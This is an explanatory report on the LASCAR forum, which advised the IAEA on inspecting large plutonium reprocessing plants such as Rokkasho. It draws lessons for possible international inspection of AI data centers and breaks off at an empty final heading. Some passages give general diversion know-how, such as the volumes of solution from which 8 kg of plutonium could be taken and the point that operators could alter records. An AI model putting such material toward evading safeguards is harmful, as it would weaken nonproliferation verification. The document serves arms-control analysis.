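# The LASCAR forum and the advance design of inspection for reprocessing plants and AI data centers

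## Reprocessing plants, AI data centers and international inspection

LASCAR, short for Large Scale Reprocessing Plant Safeguards, was a forum of nuclear experts that met from 1988 to 1992 to advise the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on how to inspect large reprocessing plants. Japan had decided to build a plant at Rokkasho, in the north, that would extract about eight tonnes of plutonium a year from spent reactor fuel. The IAEA treats eight kilograms as potentially enough for a bomb. The agency had never fully inspected a plant of that size, and there was concern abroad about whether it could. Experts from five countries therefore worked with the IAEA and its European counterpart, Euratom, on inspection methods before construction began. The forum did not negotiate a treaty, and its technical recommendations were not binding.

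Some researchers now propose international inspection also for the data centers that train and run artificial intelligence. No agreement provides for it yet. But companies are building the largest of these data centers now, and their choices of layout, wiring and instruments will make later inspection easier or harder, whether or not they plan for it.

### From spent fuel to oxide powder

A nuclear reactor turns part of its uranium fuel into plutonium. A reprocessing plant dissolves the spent fuel and chemically separates out the plutonium and leftover uranium. Almost all such plants use the PUREX process, though their layouts differ considerably. The *Global Fissile Material Report 2008*, by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent group of arms-control experts, traces the material through the Rokkasho plant.

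Fuel assemblies arrive from the reactors in casks, and the operator stores the assemblies in ponds. Machines then move them to the head end of the plant, shear them into small pieces and feed the pieces into boiling nitric acid. The acid dissolves the fuel but leaves the metal tubes that held it, and these "hulls" go into drums as waste. The operator clarifies the solution and runs it into the input accountability tank, a calibrated vessel in which staff measure the liquid's volume and plutonium concentration.

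This tank gives the first good measurement of how much plutonium has entered the plant. Until then, everyone depends on the reactor operator's calculation of how much the fuel should contain, which the panel says has an uncertainty of 3 to 10 percent, sometimes more. At the tank, the uncertainty falls to between 0.3 and 1 percent, so inspectors care a great deal about whether any solution could bypass the tank.

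The solution passes from the tank to the main separation process in measured batches. An organic solvent mixed into the acid separates the uranium and plutonium from the fission products, the intensely radioactive remains of split atoms. Later stages separate the uranium from the plutonium and purify both. At Rokkasho, the operator then blends the plutonium solution with some of the uranium solution, dries and heats the mixture until it becomes an oxide, and mills it to an even powder, the raw material for mixed-oxide reactor fuel. Staff sample the powder, can it and weigh the cans. The fission products go into molten glass, which sets in canisters for long-term storage.

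Inspectors can count items at both ends of this sequence. A camera can follow a fuel assembly out of the pond because it is a large object, and a sealed can of powder does not need reweighing while its seal stays intact. In between, the material is liquid. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a study by a research office of the US Congress, explains why this stage is hard to inspect. The streams change composition and concentration many times, and they are so radioactive that staff must handle them remotely, behind thick shielding. Computers monitor the process closely, but hardly anyone gets near the material. An inspector who receives a sample has to establish that it came from the tank on the label. Some equipment, such as the evaporators, is not suited to direct measurement, and it may hold a tenth of the plutonium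 in process. The shielding of a large plant also has more than 1,000 penetrations for pipes and lines, and inspectors may need to rule out any of them as a route for plutonium.

The same conditions hamper anyone who wants to steal from the plant. Solution from the dissolver contains only about 2 grams of plutonium per liter, so a diverter would have to remove some 4,000 liters of very radioactive acid to obtain 8 kg, and replace it with something that gave similar instrument readings. The task gets easier later in the process, where 8 kg could come from about 800 liters of solution in the last extraction cycle, or from 30 or 40 liters of concentrated liquor from the final evaporator.

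### Who inspects, and where they may go

Inspection begins with the plant's operator, which measures the nuclear material and keeps the accounts. At Rokkasho, the operator is Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited. A national inspectorate sets the accounting rules, checks the operator and supplies the state's declarations to the IAEA. The IAEA, an intergovernmental organization founded in 1957, verifies those declarations. It calls this work safeguards, meaning measures to verify that nobody has diverted declared nuclear material to weapons. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, runs a separate inspectorate under European law. At the time of the forum, it covered all civilian nuclear material in the member states of the European Community, so a German plant had inspectors from both Euratom and the IAEA.

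The IAEA can inspect a plant only under a safeguards agreement with the state concerned. If the state refuses an inspection, the agency can only take the matter to the United Nations Security Council. The safeguards a state must accept depend on its status under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970. States without nuclear weapons that join the treaty must accept safeguards on all nuclear material in their territory. Japan is one of these states, so a commercial plant there is subject to full IAEA inspection from the day spent fuel arrives.

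France, the United Kingdom and the United States are nuclear-weapon states under the treaty and have no such duty. They have instead made voluntary offers to open facilities of their choosing to inspection. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the French and British offers usually covered only parts of a reprocessing plant, such as the fuel ponds and the product stores, and left out the difficult liquid section between them. States without nuclear weapons have repeatedly complained that this arrangement puts their nuclear industries at a competitive disadvantage.

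It also affected what the IAEA knew about large plants. By 1995 France had two plants at La Hague that could each reprocess 800 tonnes of fuel a year, and Britain was commissioning a plant at Sellafield that could reprocess 1,200. The older American plants at Hanford, Savannah River and Idaho served the weapons program and were closed to international inspectors. So the engineers who understood large plants worked mostly in countries where the IAEA had little access, while Japan was building the first large plant that the IAEA would have to inspect from end to end.

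### Keeping accounts of plutonium

To judge how much missing plutonium would matter, the IAEA uses the significant quantity, the amount of material from which one cannot rule out the possibility of making a bomb. For plutonium, this is 8 kg.

To look for a loss of that size, the operator and the IAEA divide a plant into material balance areas. They can measure whatever crosses an area's boundary and take stock of what is inside. Rokkasho has five areas: one from the fuel ponds to the input accountability tank, one for separation and purification, and one each for waste treatment, conversion to powder and product storage. Safeguards specialists used to think that more areas would mean better inspection. By the mid-1990s, the Office of Technology Assessment reports, they had realized that each extra boundary brought more paperwork for the operator, the state and the IAEA, and they preferred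 to gather more data inside the existing areas.

For each area the operator closes the books at regular intervals and works out the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

In a hypothetical example, the separation area of a plant about the size of Rokkasho starts a month with 120 kg of plutonium in its vessels. It receives 670 kg in dissolved fuel and sends on 660 kg in product and waste. At the end of the month, staff measure 126 kg in the vessels. The MUF is 120 + 670 − 660 − 126, or 4 kg.

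That is half a significant quantity, and inspectors cannot tell from the number alone what happened to it. Somebody may have taken it, or some of it may remain as residue in pipes and at the bottom of tanks. It may also never have existed, since a half-percent error in measuring the receipts comes to more than 3 kg. Such errors grow with throughput, which is the main reason a method adequate for a small plant has problems at 8,000 kg a year. A MUF close to zero does not prove that nothing was taken either, because an operator who had removed plutonium could alter an entry to hide the gap. Inspectors therefore measure some of the same material themselves and compare their values with the operator's.

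### Inspection before Rokkasho

In 1969 the IAEA inspected a reprocessing plant for the first time, at West Valley in New York State. The United States had volunteered fuel from two reactors as a test case. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009), a history written for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, describes a modest exercise. The plant was already running, and the inspectors mostly watched the staff take measurements and copied readings from the operator's instruments. The plant's commercial customers were in some ways more demanding, because their payments depended on the results. Their agents began sending diluted samples to independent laboratories, a practice the IAEA later adopted. The visits showed that inspectors needed more measurements of their own.

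The Karlsruhe plant in West Germany, which ran from 1971 to 1990, was the first to need inspectors on duty or on call around the clock. It was small enough for them to learn their way around. Its paper strip charts let them see at a glance what the process was doing, and they copied the traces for 25 tanks by hand to check the operator's account of events. The charts belonged to the operator and had no protection against tampering, but forging many of them consistently would have taken a lot of work. The IAEA was nevertheless surprised to learn that the operator was filtering samples before analysis, so the measurements missed particles of undissolved fuel and any plutonium in them.

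Tokai, Japan's first reprocessing plant, started in 1978 and could treat about three times as much fuel. The IAEA kept one inspector there on each of three daily shifts and sent more for a monthly stocktaking. The United States organized a program of trials at the plant, the Tokai Advanced Safeguards Technology Experiment, which produced more accurate instruments for measuring tank volumes and early work on near-real-time accountancy. This method closes material balances every few days or weeks and tests them as a series. Studies of it began at Tokai in 1978, but inspectors did not start using it there until 1991.

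In 1987 the IAEA began an improvement plan for Tokai that lasted about ten years and started with a list of 28 needs. Its findings included that the agency did not understand the plant's operations well enough, that safeguards had not been a priority for the plant's builders or operators, and that the IAEA had had little or no say in the early design. Early attempts to retrofit inspection equipment had been unusable or inadequate.

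Ehinger and Johnson give examples of this. Tokai's original instruments could not feed data to a computer, so the operator had to install new ones as the technology became available. Running data lines through the finished plant proved nearly impossible. An automatic system for taking samples without an inspector present would have saved much labor, but the parties concluded that installing one would be too intrusive and too expensive. The IAEA's own rules contributed to the problem, because at the time of the early inspections a state had to notify the agency of a new plant only six months before operation, when the building was complete and commissioning was probably under way. In a shorter account, *Designing and Operating for Safeguards*, Johnson and Ehinger (2010) describe early dialogue between the parties as the most valuable lesson of these years, because it allows them to design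 the inspection system together with the plant.

Rokkasho's annual capacity is about eight times Tokai's. The table gives approximate annual capacities. The plutonium figure for Tokai is an estimate based on fuel containing about one percent plutonium, as at the other two plants.

| Plant | Spent fuel (tonnes a year) | Plutonium (kg a year) | Significant quantities a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karlsruhe | 30 | 300 | 38 |
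| Tokai | 100 | 1,000 | 125 |
| Rokkasho | 800 | 8,000 | 1,000 |

An earlier test at this scale had nearly taken place. In the 1970s an American company built a plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, to reprocess five tonnes of fuel a day, and US laboratories tried out new safeguards instruments there. But a presidential directive suspended commercial reprocessing in 1977, and Barnwell closed in 1983. When the IAEA turned to Rokkasho in 1987, it could draw on experience at Karlsruhe and Tokai but had no guideline for larger plants.

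### What a hyperscale AI data center is

An AI data center is a site that mainly runs large numbers of linked AI chips. "Hyperscale" is the industry's loose term for the biggest ones. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks these sites, counts buildings as one data center if they are near each other, usually within 10 km, and share a hardware owner or an operator.

The chips are graphics processors, mostly from Nvidia, or custom designs such as Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. They sit in servers with ordinary processors and storage, and the servers stand in racks. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes a standard Nvidia rack that holds 72 chips, stands a little over two meters tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in a conventional data center. Cables and switches connect the racks so that thousands of chips can work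 on one job. Air cannot easily remove this much heat, so most new sites pump liquid through metal plates on the chips and release the heat outdoors through large banks of cooling equipment, which are clearly visible in satellite images. Power comes from the grid, gas turbines on or near the site, or both, with diesel generators as backup.

AI data centers are built quickly. Contractors began clearing land in New Carlisle, Indiana, in February 2024, and the first seven buildings were running by June 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. Those buildings held nearly 500,000 Trainium chips.

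The company that owns a data center's chips is often not the one that uses them. Amazon owns the chips at New Carlisle, and the AI developer Anthropic runs its models on them. In May 2026 Anthropic also agreed to take the entire capacity of a Memphis site that belongs to a competitor, SpaceXAI (Epoch AI, *Colossus 1*). Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* reports that a second SpaceXAI site in Memphis has three users, including SpaceXAI itself. A single computing cluster can also be spread over several places. Amazon's Project Rainier, which includes New Carlisle, extends over Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi, according to Albergotti (2025), *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude*. A reprocessing plant has one operator who can answer for the whole site, but at a data center an inspector might need the chip owner for one question and a tenant for the next. Epoch AI's *Methodology*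 cautions that outsiders cannot always identify either.

These were the largest sites at the end of November 2026, according to Epoch AI's estimates. "IT power" is the capacity available to the computing equipment alone; cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 percent.

| Site | Chip owner | Users | IT power (megawatts) | Computing capacity (thousand H100 equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 | 1,475 |
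| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019 |
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 676 | 770 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | Microsoft, OpenAI | 636 | 769 |

The 99 sites that Epoch AI covers have a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* projects that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin will reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028, compared with the average of about 800 megawatts that the city of San Diego draws. Epoch AI bases its estimates on satellite images, permits and company statements. It thinks that about four in five of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of some sites with similar capacities is uncertain.

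The last column measures computing power in H100 equivalents rather than counting physical chips. One H100 equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that newer models have overtaken. The half million Trainium chips in New Carlisle's first seven buildings amount to only about 300,000 H100 equivalents. SpaceXAI's chips are rated at more than one H100 equivalent each. The whole company is heading for 1.44 million chips this year, according to *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026), yet Colossus 2 alone is rated at slightly more than 1.44 million H100 equivalents.

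Most of the known large sites are in the United States, though Epoch AI's coverage elsewhere is thinner. According to the Global Times' *World's largest single AI computing facility enters operation in China's Ulanqab* (2026), the Chinese company Envision opened a campus at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia in August 2026 with a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts, and calls it the largest single AI computing facility in the world. Much of that capacity does not appear to be available yet. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate* describes an 800-megawatt project with the first 120 megawatts delivered. Because the United States and China are both nuclear-weapon states, neither has had to accept the full inspection that Japan accepts at Rokkasho.

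Researchers propose inspecting AI data centers because states may refuse to limit their own AI programs if they cannot tell whether rivals are doing the same. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give the example of requiring developers to test advanced models for their usefulness in obtaining weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any unmanageable risk, before releasing them widely. They focus on activities that use thousands of AI chips for months, so inspectors could leave smaller users alone and concentrate on large data centers. Inspectors would have to verify that declared uses of the chips comply with the rules, check known sites for undeclared uses, and look for hidden sites. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually do all this without exposing models, data or code to theft, but they expect that determined states could evade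 the technical measures until much more research and testing is done.

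## Bringing states, inspectors and operators together

In 1987 the Japanese government offered the IAEA extra money to review the technology for inspecting large reprocessing plants. The agency had little to spare. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, its member states had allowed its budget no real growth since 1985, although its workload kept growing. The IAEA reported in *The Annual Report for 1988* (1989) that its safeguards covered 10.9 tonnes of separated plutonium outside reactor cores at the end of 1988, up from 8.8 tonnes a year earlier.

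Japan's offer led to the creation of LASCAR, which held its first meeting in Tokyo from 17 to 21 October 1988.

### How the forum worked

*Safeguards in the chemical separation area of a reprocessing plant* (1991), a paper from British Nuclear Fuels, the company that ran Sellafield, describes the forum's two levels of work. Senior officials met once a year in plenary session to agree on the general direction, with whichever country was hosting as chair. Working groups, each with a permanent chairman, met twice a year and carried out the studies. Britain chaired Group 2B, which studied the chemical separation area, the liquid part of the plant and the hardest to inspect. This area runs from just after the measurement in the input accountability tank to the measurement of the final products.

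After Tokyo, participants met at Sellafield in early 1989 and in Avignon in June 1990, where they held the third plenary. They held the fifth and last plenary in Japan in May 1992 and handed their report to the IAEA there. Kurihara, in *The Conclusions of the LASCAR Forum*, counts 19 plenary and working-group sessions in about four years. More than 50 experts from governments, laboratories and industry took part.

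Britain, at least, left the forum to engineers and safeguards specialists rather than diplomats, judging by the answers to repeated questions from members of parliament. One official from the Department of Energy's safeguards office went to the Tokyo meeting, at a cost of about £2,900, according to Hansard (1989), the official record of Parliament. A minister said in December 1988 that the Foreign Office had sent nobody and committed no resources (Hansard, 1988). By 1992 a typical British delegation consisted of one official from the Department of Trade and Industry and two people from industry (Hansard, 1992).

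The IAEA's annual report for 1988 describes LASCAR as a forum for exchanging information and lists the agency as a participant. The forum had no power over the IAEA or any state. *A Progress Report on LASCAR*, by Jennekens and Someya (1990) of the IAEA and Japan's Science and Technology Agency, describes the forum's purpose as helping the IAEA with information and expert advice. The forum examined existing technology, work in progress and what still needed research.

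### The plants and the interests behind them

LASCAR dealt only with future plants. A member of parliament asked whether the Tokyo meeting had discussed inspection arrangements at Sellafield's existing reprocessing works, and a minister replied that it had not (Hansard, 1988). The Office of Technology Assessment links the forum to four plants that were new or planned at the time.

| Plant | Country | Capacity (tonnes of spent fuel a year) | Status in 1995 | IAEA inspection |
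|---|---|---|---|---|
| UP3, La Hague | France | 800 | Operating since 1990 | Limited, by voluntary offer |
| THORP, Sellafield | United Kingdom | 1,200 | In commissioning | Limited, by voluntary offer |
| Wackersdorf | Germany | 500 | Canceled | Full, had it been built |
| Rokkasho | Japan | 800 | Under construction | Full |

Japan had the most at stake. It had to accept full inspection at Rokkasho, and other governments could create difficulties for the project if they doubted that inspection could work there. West Germany was in the same position while it still planned to build Wackersdorf. France and Britain did not have to open the liquid sections of their plants to the IAEA, but Euratom inspected both plants. Their operators therefore had their own reasons to care what inspectors would ask for, and they had experience that nobody else could supply.

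The United States had given up commercial reprocessing, but it contributed the work of its national laboratories, which had been developing safeguards instruments since the early 1970s. The forum gave the IAEA a chance to learn about large plants from the people who designed and ran them.

### Two earlier efforts

Japan, the United States, France and the IAEA had already cooperated in this way at Tokai, in an exercise known as TASTEX. It ran from February 1978 to May 1981 and consisted of 13 tasks, according to *PNC activities in international safeguards cooperation*, a paper from the Japanese state corporation PNC. Ehinger and Johnson report that the partners developed a way to prepare samples on resin beads so that the IAEA could send them to its own distant laboratory for analysis. The partners also explored measuring plutonium concentration with X-rays.

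TASTEX could test whether an instrument worked in a real plant, but Tokai was already built, so the partners had to fit their equipment around it. LASCAR could not test instruments in place because it dealt with a plant that did not yet exist, but it had a chance to influence the design.

The Hexapartite Safeguards Project had to deal with a different problem, secrecy at plants that enrich uranium in gas centrifuges. These fast-spinning machines separate the lighter, fissile uranium from the heavier kind, and operators connect them in groups called cascades. Inspectors who stayed outside the cascade area could not easily tell whether the operator had rearranged the cascades to make weapon-grade uranium. But if they went in, they might learn how the centrifuges worked, and that knowledge had commercial value and could help another country make bombs.

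*The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017) uses released American, British and German government papers to show how hard it was to bring the parties together. Disagreements, especially about access to sensitive areas, had delayed a standard inspection approach for more than a decade before the project began. After it began, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, which shared a centrifuge program, still struggled to agree on a common position. By late 1981 the British and Germans feared that the Dutch would make a separate deal with the inspectors over the Almelo plant.

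There was also mistrust between governments. Some suspected that the United States wanted to keep other countries from enriching and reprocessing at all. Germany and Japan disagreed with the United States about whether inspectors should look for undeclared material and activities or only verify what a state had declared. At first, it was not certain that the parties would agree to talk.

Six countries with centrifuge technology started the project with the IAEA and Euratom in November 1980. In February 1983 they settled on "limited-frequency unannounced access". Menzel (1984) explains in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* that this approach lets IAEA inspectors enter the cascade areas without warning, but only a limited number of times. They do the rest of their work outside. The operator keeps most of its secrets, but if it rearranged the machines, it could never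 be sure of hiding the work before an inspector arrived.

The participants also wanted the approach to apply equally to every country with the technology, according to *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards*. All the participating states, including the two with nuclear weapons, made a diplomatic commitment to use it at their present and future centrifuge plants, even though they had not settled their argument about what inspection was ultimately for. Trust was still fragile in the mid-1980s, when the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked out the details for an American plant in Ohio.

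### Advice or commitments

LASCAR produced only advice, for good reason. Japan was already bound to accept inspection, so it needed no new legal duty. The IAEA did need to know how to inspect a much larger plant. Because the experts were not negotiating, they could discuss the weaknesses of a measurement method without conceding anything on behalf of their governments, and no legislature had to approve the result.

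The IAEA, Japan and the operator then had to turn the advice into an inspection system. The agency formally set up a project office for Rokkasho in 1991, while the forum was still meeting. Although the forum had no formal authority, Ehinger and Johnson write that its recommendations had a great impact on the basic design of the safeguards there. They also write that some of the measures needed more money and technology than the members had expected.

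The arrangement was also lopsided. French and British experts helped work out what Japan should accept at Rokkasho, but their own governments were under no obligation to accept the same at La Hague or Sellafield. The centrifuge project addressed this problem by committing to equal treatment. Such a commitment takes longer to obtain and involves diplomats again, but it may be indispensable among competitors, because few companies will volunteer for inspection that their rivals can avoid.

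### Operators in the room

Plant operators were members of LASCAR. Without them, the forum would have been designing inspection for a kind of plant that inspectors had barely seen. The IAEA had learned from the filtered samples at Karlsruhe how much it could miss. Operators can also point out early that an instrument will not survive acid and radiation, or that a proposed procedure would stop production for a week.

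But operators have an interest in light inspection, and an even stronger one in hearing that inspection is possible. According to Kurihara, who worked for PNC, the forum's main conclusion was that a wide range of techniques was available for effective safeguards at the large plants expected in the 1990s. Three years later the Office of Technology Assessment wrote that the IAEA had not shown that it could safeguard a plant like Rokkasho to the standard it applied at smaller plants, and had not considered that it might be unable to. The forum's conclusion may have been right, since safeguards include much more than measuring plutonium, but almost nobody taking part would have gained from concluding the opposite.

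This difficulty was familiar in a small field, where anyone who knew enough to help was likely to be subject to inspection. Japan had been running a program to support IAEA safeguards since 1981, and PNC and the Japan Atomic Energy Research Institute did most of the work. *Some thoughts on interface between international safeguards and facility operation* points out that these were also the two organizations the IAEA inspected most.

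If anything guarded against capture, it was the presence in the forum of two inspectorates, several governments, and laboratories that did not run large plants. A stronger safeguard would be to have independent specialists try to defeat each proposed measure on paper, and to publish how many ways they found.

### Who pays, and who can read the results

Japan paid a large part of the forum's costs. A host state has good reasons to do this, since it wants the plant to open on time and cannot wait for an underfunded agency to work out how to inspect it. The contribution was probably small compared with the cost of the plant, and it paid for expertise from four other countries.

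The drawback is that whoever pays can affect which questions get asked. LASCAR's task was to help develop "effective and efficient" safeguards for commercial plants, which assumed that the plants would run. Its task did not include asking whether they should run if the safeguards fell short, and it is unclear whether anyone had that job. Japan did at least send its money through the IAEA and share the chair with other countries. Both precautions are easy to take and would be worth copying.

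The forum's papers were confidential. A minister told Parliament in January 1989 that the participants had exchanged information in confidence, and Hansard (1989) records a similar reply in May about the meeting at Sellafield. Without confidentiality, companies would have been unlikely to discuss unfinished plants. Some details of a reprocessing plant would also be useful to anyone planning to divert plutonium from it.

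Members published some conference papers about their work, but according to the Office of Technology Assessment, the only public document from the forum itself was a booklet, the IAEA's *Report of the Lascar Forum* (1992). The copy indexed by the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, has 14 pages, so outsiders could read the conclusions but not check most of the reasoning. The forum also did not report to the 1990 review conference of the non-proliferation treaty. A minister explained in Hansard's entry *reprocessing plants* that the forum had not finished its work.

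The older projects were more open than LASCAR. The IAEA published the results of the Tokai exercise in a technical report, *Tastex* (1982), and Menzel's article explained the essentials of the centrifuge inspection approach, even though that project was built around protecting secrets. LASCAR seems to have withheld more than it needed to, since a forum can keep plant drawings confidential and still publish the methods it considered, its reasons for rejecting some of them and the assumptions behind its conclusions.

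### Who would belong in an AI forum

For AI data centers, the list of participants would be longer. It would have to include the governments with the largest sites on their territory, above all the United States and China. Countries that host smaller sites or mainly buy computing power from abroad would also want a say, because they are exposed to the risks the large sites create and may one day have to accept inspection themselves.

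Chip makers would be needed because they know what a chip can measure about its own activity and how someone might falsify the result. Nvidia is the obvious candidate, but Google and Amazon design their own chips and would also have to take part. Cloud operators such as Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle know the buildings, the networks and the records customers leave. AI developers know what a large training run involves, which the hardware's owner may not.

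The owner of a site's chips is often not the company that uses them, so a sensible forum would represent owners and users separately and ask them to work through the same example site together. At Colossus 2, for instance, two of the three users might object to SpaceXAI telling inspectors about their work.

The forum would also have to deal with companies that are more independent of governments. British Nuclear Fuels and Cogema, the French operator, were state-owned. The American AI companies are private and compete with each other for customers, staff and chips. A government can invite them to a technical forum, but it would probably need a legal requirement or a commercial incentive to keep them there once the discussion turned to what they would have to reveal.

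The centrifuge project is a better precedent than LASCAR for protecting secrets. An AI developer's most valuable possession is its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Someone who copies them can use the model without paying to train it. This is worse than an inspector glimpsing a centrifuge, because anyone who wanted to exploit that glimpse would still have to build the machine. Developers would first want to know what inspectors could see, and they might refuse to discuss anything else until they had an answer. Data center inspections could use some form of the centrifuge project's arrangement, with routine checks outside the sensitive area and rare, unannounced access to it.

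A similar forum for AI data centers would have no inspectorate taking part, because none exists. Three of OpenAI's founders suggested in 2023 that the most advanced AI efforts would eventually need something like the IAEA, and others have made similar proposals. The IAEA and Euratom brought their experience of inspection to LASCAR, and the IAEA also received the report and had staff who would have to use it. Advice on inspecting data centers would have no such recipient.

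A small team could stand in for an inspectorate in the forum, stating what it would need to see and refusing answers that rest on the operator's word. Some members could come from government bodies that test AI models, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which have technical staff and some experience of working with developers. Others could be former IAEA inspectors, who know what it is like to depend on an operator's instruments. If states later created a real agency, this team could become the start of its technical staff. It would be a poor substitute in one respect, since it would have no legal right to enter any facility.

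A forum for data centers would also need a sponsor, as LASCAR had in Japan. Japan paid because it had accepted a duty to be inspected and wanted to keep building reprocessing plants. The American and Chinese governments have no such duty for data centers. A more likely sponsor is a country that needs imported chips and wants to reassure the country that supplies them. It could offer a data center that is still being designed and pay for the experts, much as Japan did, in the hope of getting more chips in return. The forum would then have a real data center to study, although not one of those that matter most.

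### Allies and rivals

LASCAR may be less useful as a precedent than all of this suggests. Its five countries were allies or close partners. Japan was already subject to a treaty and a safeguards agreement, and the IAEA had been inspecting nuclear plants for decades. The members could concentrate on technical questions because other people had settled the political ones years before. The United States and China are rivals with no treaty on AI and no agency to enforce one, and each has reason to fear that the other would use technical talks to learn its secrets or to work out how to cheat. On this view, an AI version of LASCAR would take up the technical questions before anyone had settled the political ones.

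A similar forum for AI data centers would also have to work faster. LASCAR ran from October 1988 to May 1992, and Rokkasho was still under construction when it finished. Amazon got the first seven buildings at New Carlisle running in about 16 months. If the capacity of the largest AI data center kept doubling every seven months, it would double about six times in the time LASCAR took.

The usual reply is that technical work can come before political agreement, and some evidence supports this. Members of the centrifuge project agreed on inspection measures while they still disagreed about the purpose of inspection. They were mostly allies, but Cold War rivals also worked together on technical problems. According to the IAEA, fusion researchers from Japan, the Soviet Union, the United States and the European Community met in Vienna at its invitation in April 1988, six months before the first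 LASCAR meeting, to begin designing an experimental reactor together. That work was easier because the participants were not trying to detect violations by one another.

The detection of nuclear tests is a closer case. From 1976, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to design an international network of seismic stations, which they later tested. Earlier talks on a comprehensive test ban had failed, and negotiations on the present treaty did not begin until 1994. Much of the technical work on monitoring was ready by then, and governments completed the text in 1996. The treaty has still not entered into force, so the scientists' preparation could not make up for missing political will, but it did mean that governments no longer had good reason to wait for lack of technical options.

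China and the United States also have more experience of international inspection than the comparison with LASCAR suggests. The United States opened West Valley to the IAEA in 1969, and China agreed in 1988 to place some of its civilian nuclear facilities under the agency's safeguards. Each government chose what to offer, and neither included its weapons program. But officials in both countries have had to think about what a foreign inspector may see and how to protect everything else.

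The objection is strong against any plan that treats a technical forum as a route to agreement. It is weaker against a forum that aims only to find out what inspection could and could not establish, so that governments know what they would be agreeing to. Rivals may need this information more than allies do, because they will want to know in advance how large the gaps in inspection are, whereas allies can accept some gaps on trust.

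Studying inspection methods also reveals ways to evade them, so participants would have to decide which findings to share with everyone. They could start with questions that reveal little sensitive information, such as how accurately inspectors can measure the power going into a building or how to seal a server rack so that nobody can open it undetected.

### Where the diplomacy stands

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, and in November of that year the two countries' presidents agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither step provided for inspection, and it is hard to see how either country could verify the presidents' agreement.

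On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

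Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026). If governments took up the idea, that oversight could grow into the inspectorate that a technical forum now lacks. But a year is very little time to create one, since participants in the centrifuge project needed more than two years to agree on access to a single type of plant.

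The Paris Call may be more useful for the companies it brought in than for what they promised. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed, and between them they use four of the five largest AI data centers that Epoch AI lists, all except Meta's Prometheus. One of them could volunteer part of a site for trials, as the United States did with West Valley and Japan with Tokai. At three of the four sites, another company owns the chips and would also have to agree. All four are in the United States, so foreign experts could hardly take part without the consent of the US government, which has not signed.

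## Setting a detection goal for plutonium and testing it against measurement error

The IAEA already had a detection goal, so LASCAR's experts did not have to choose one. In 1977 a group of specialists that advises the agency had proposed figures for how large a loss inspectors should detect, how soon and how reliably. For separated plutonium, inspectors should have at least a 90 percent chance of detecting, within a month, the loss of one significant quantity (8 kg), and no more than a 5 percent chance of raising a false alarm.

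*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) reports that the advisers called these figures provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not requirements, and that the IAEA accepted them on those terms. Cochran, who worked for an American environmental group, thought the figures too lax and wanted to cut the significant quantity to about an eighth of its value. He also pointed out that the IAEA expected a prepared state to turn plutonium compounds into metal bomb parts in one to three weeks, so a warning after a month could come too late. But it was already doubtful that inspectors could meet even the existing goal at Rokkasho.

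### How large a loss stands out from the errors

If nobody has taken anything from a plant, its material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, but measurement errors scatter the results around zero. The standard deviation, σ, measures the width of this scatter. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, about 68 percent of results fall within one σ of zero, and only 5 percent exceed 1.645σ. Inspectors who set the alarm threshold at 1.645σ therefore accept a false alarm in one balance out of twenty.

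Now suppose that somebody has removed an amount d. The results scatter around d instead of zero. For 95 percent of them to land above the alarm level, d has to be another 1.645σ higher than that level:

d = 1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ

Specialists usually round this to 3.3σ. In an example from the Office of Technology Assessment, a plant has a σ of 2 kg, so the alarm goes off at 3.29 kg, and inspectors have a 95 percent chance of catching a loss of 6.58 kg. The IAEA's 90 percent goal is slightly easier to meet and gives a factor of 2.93. The derivation would work just as well for chip-hours, since nothing in it is specific to plutonium.

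Smaller losses can also set off the alarm, with a probability of 26 percent for a loss of 1σ and 64 percent for a loss of 2σ. A government that badly wanted to avoid discovery might find even a 26 percent risk too high.

The calculation assumes that the operator has not falsified the data and that inspectors know σ, but in the 1980s they often did not. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that the IAEA's information on measurement errors was so incomplete that inspectors rarely had firm grounds to challenge an operator's figures. Inspectors miss losses if they overestimate σ and chase false alarms if they underestimate it. The IAEA later began to estimate the errors by comparing its own measurements with operators' measurements of the same material. By 1995 it had more than 50,000 pairs of measurements from various kinds of plants.

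### Eight hundred tonnes a year

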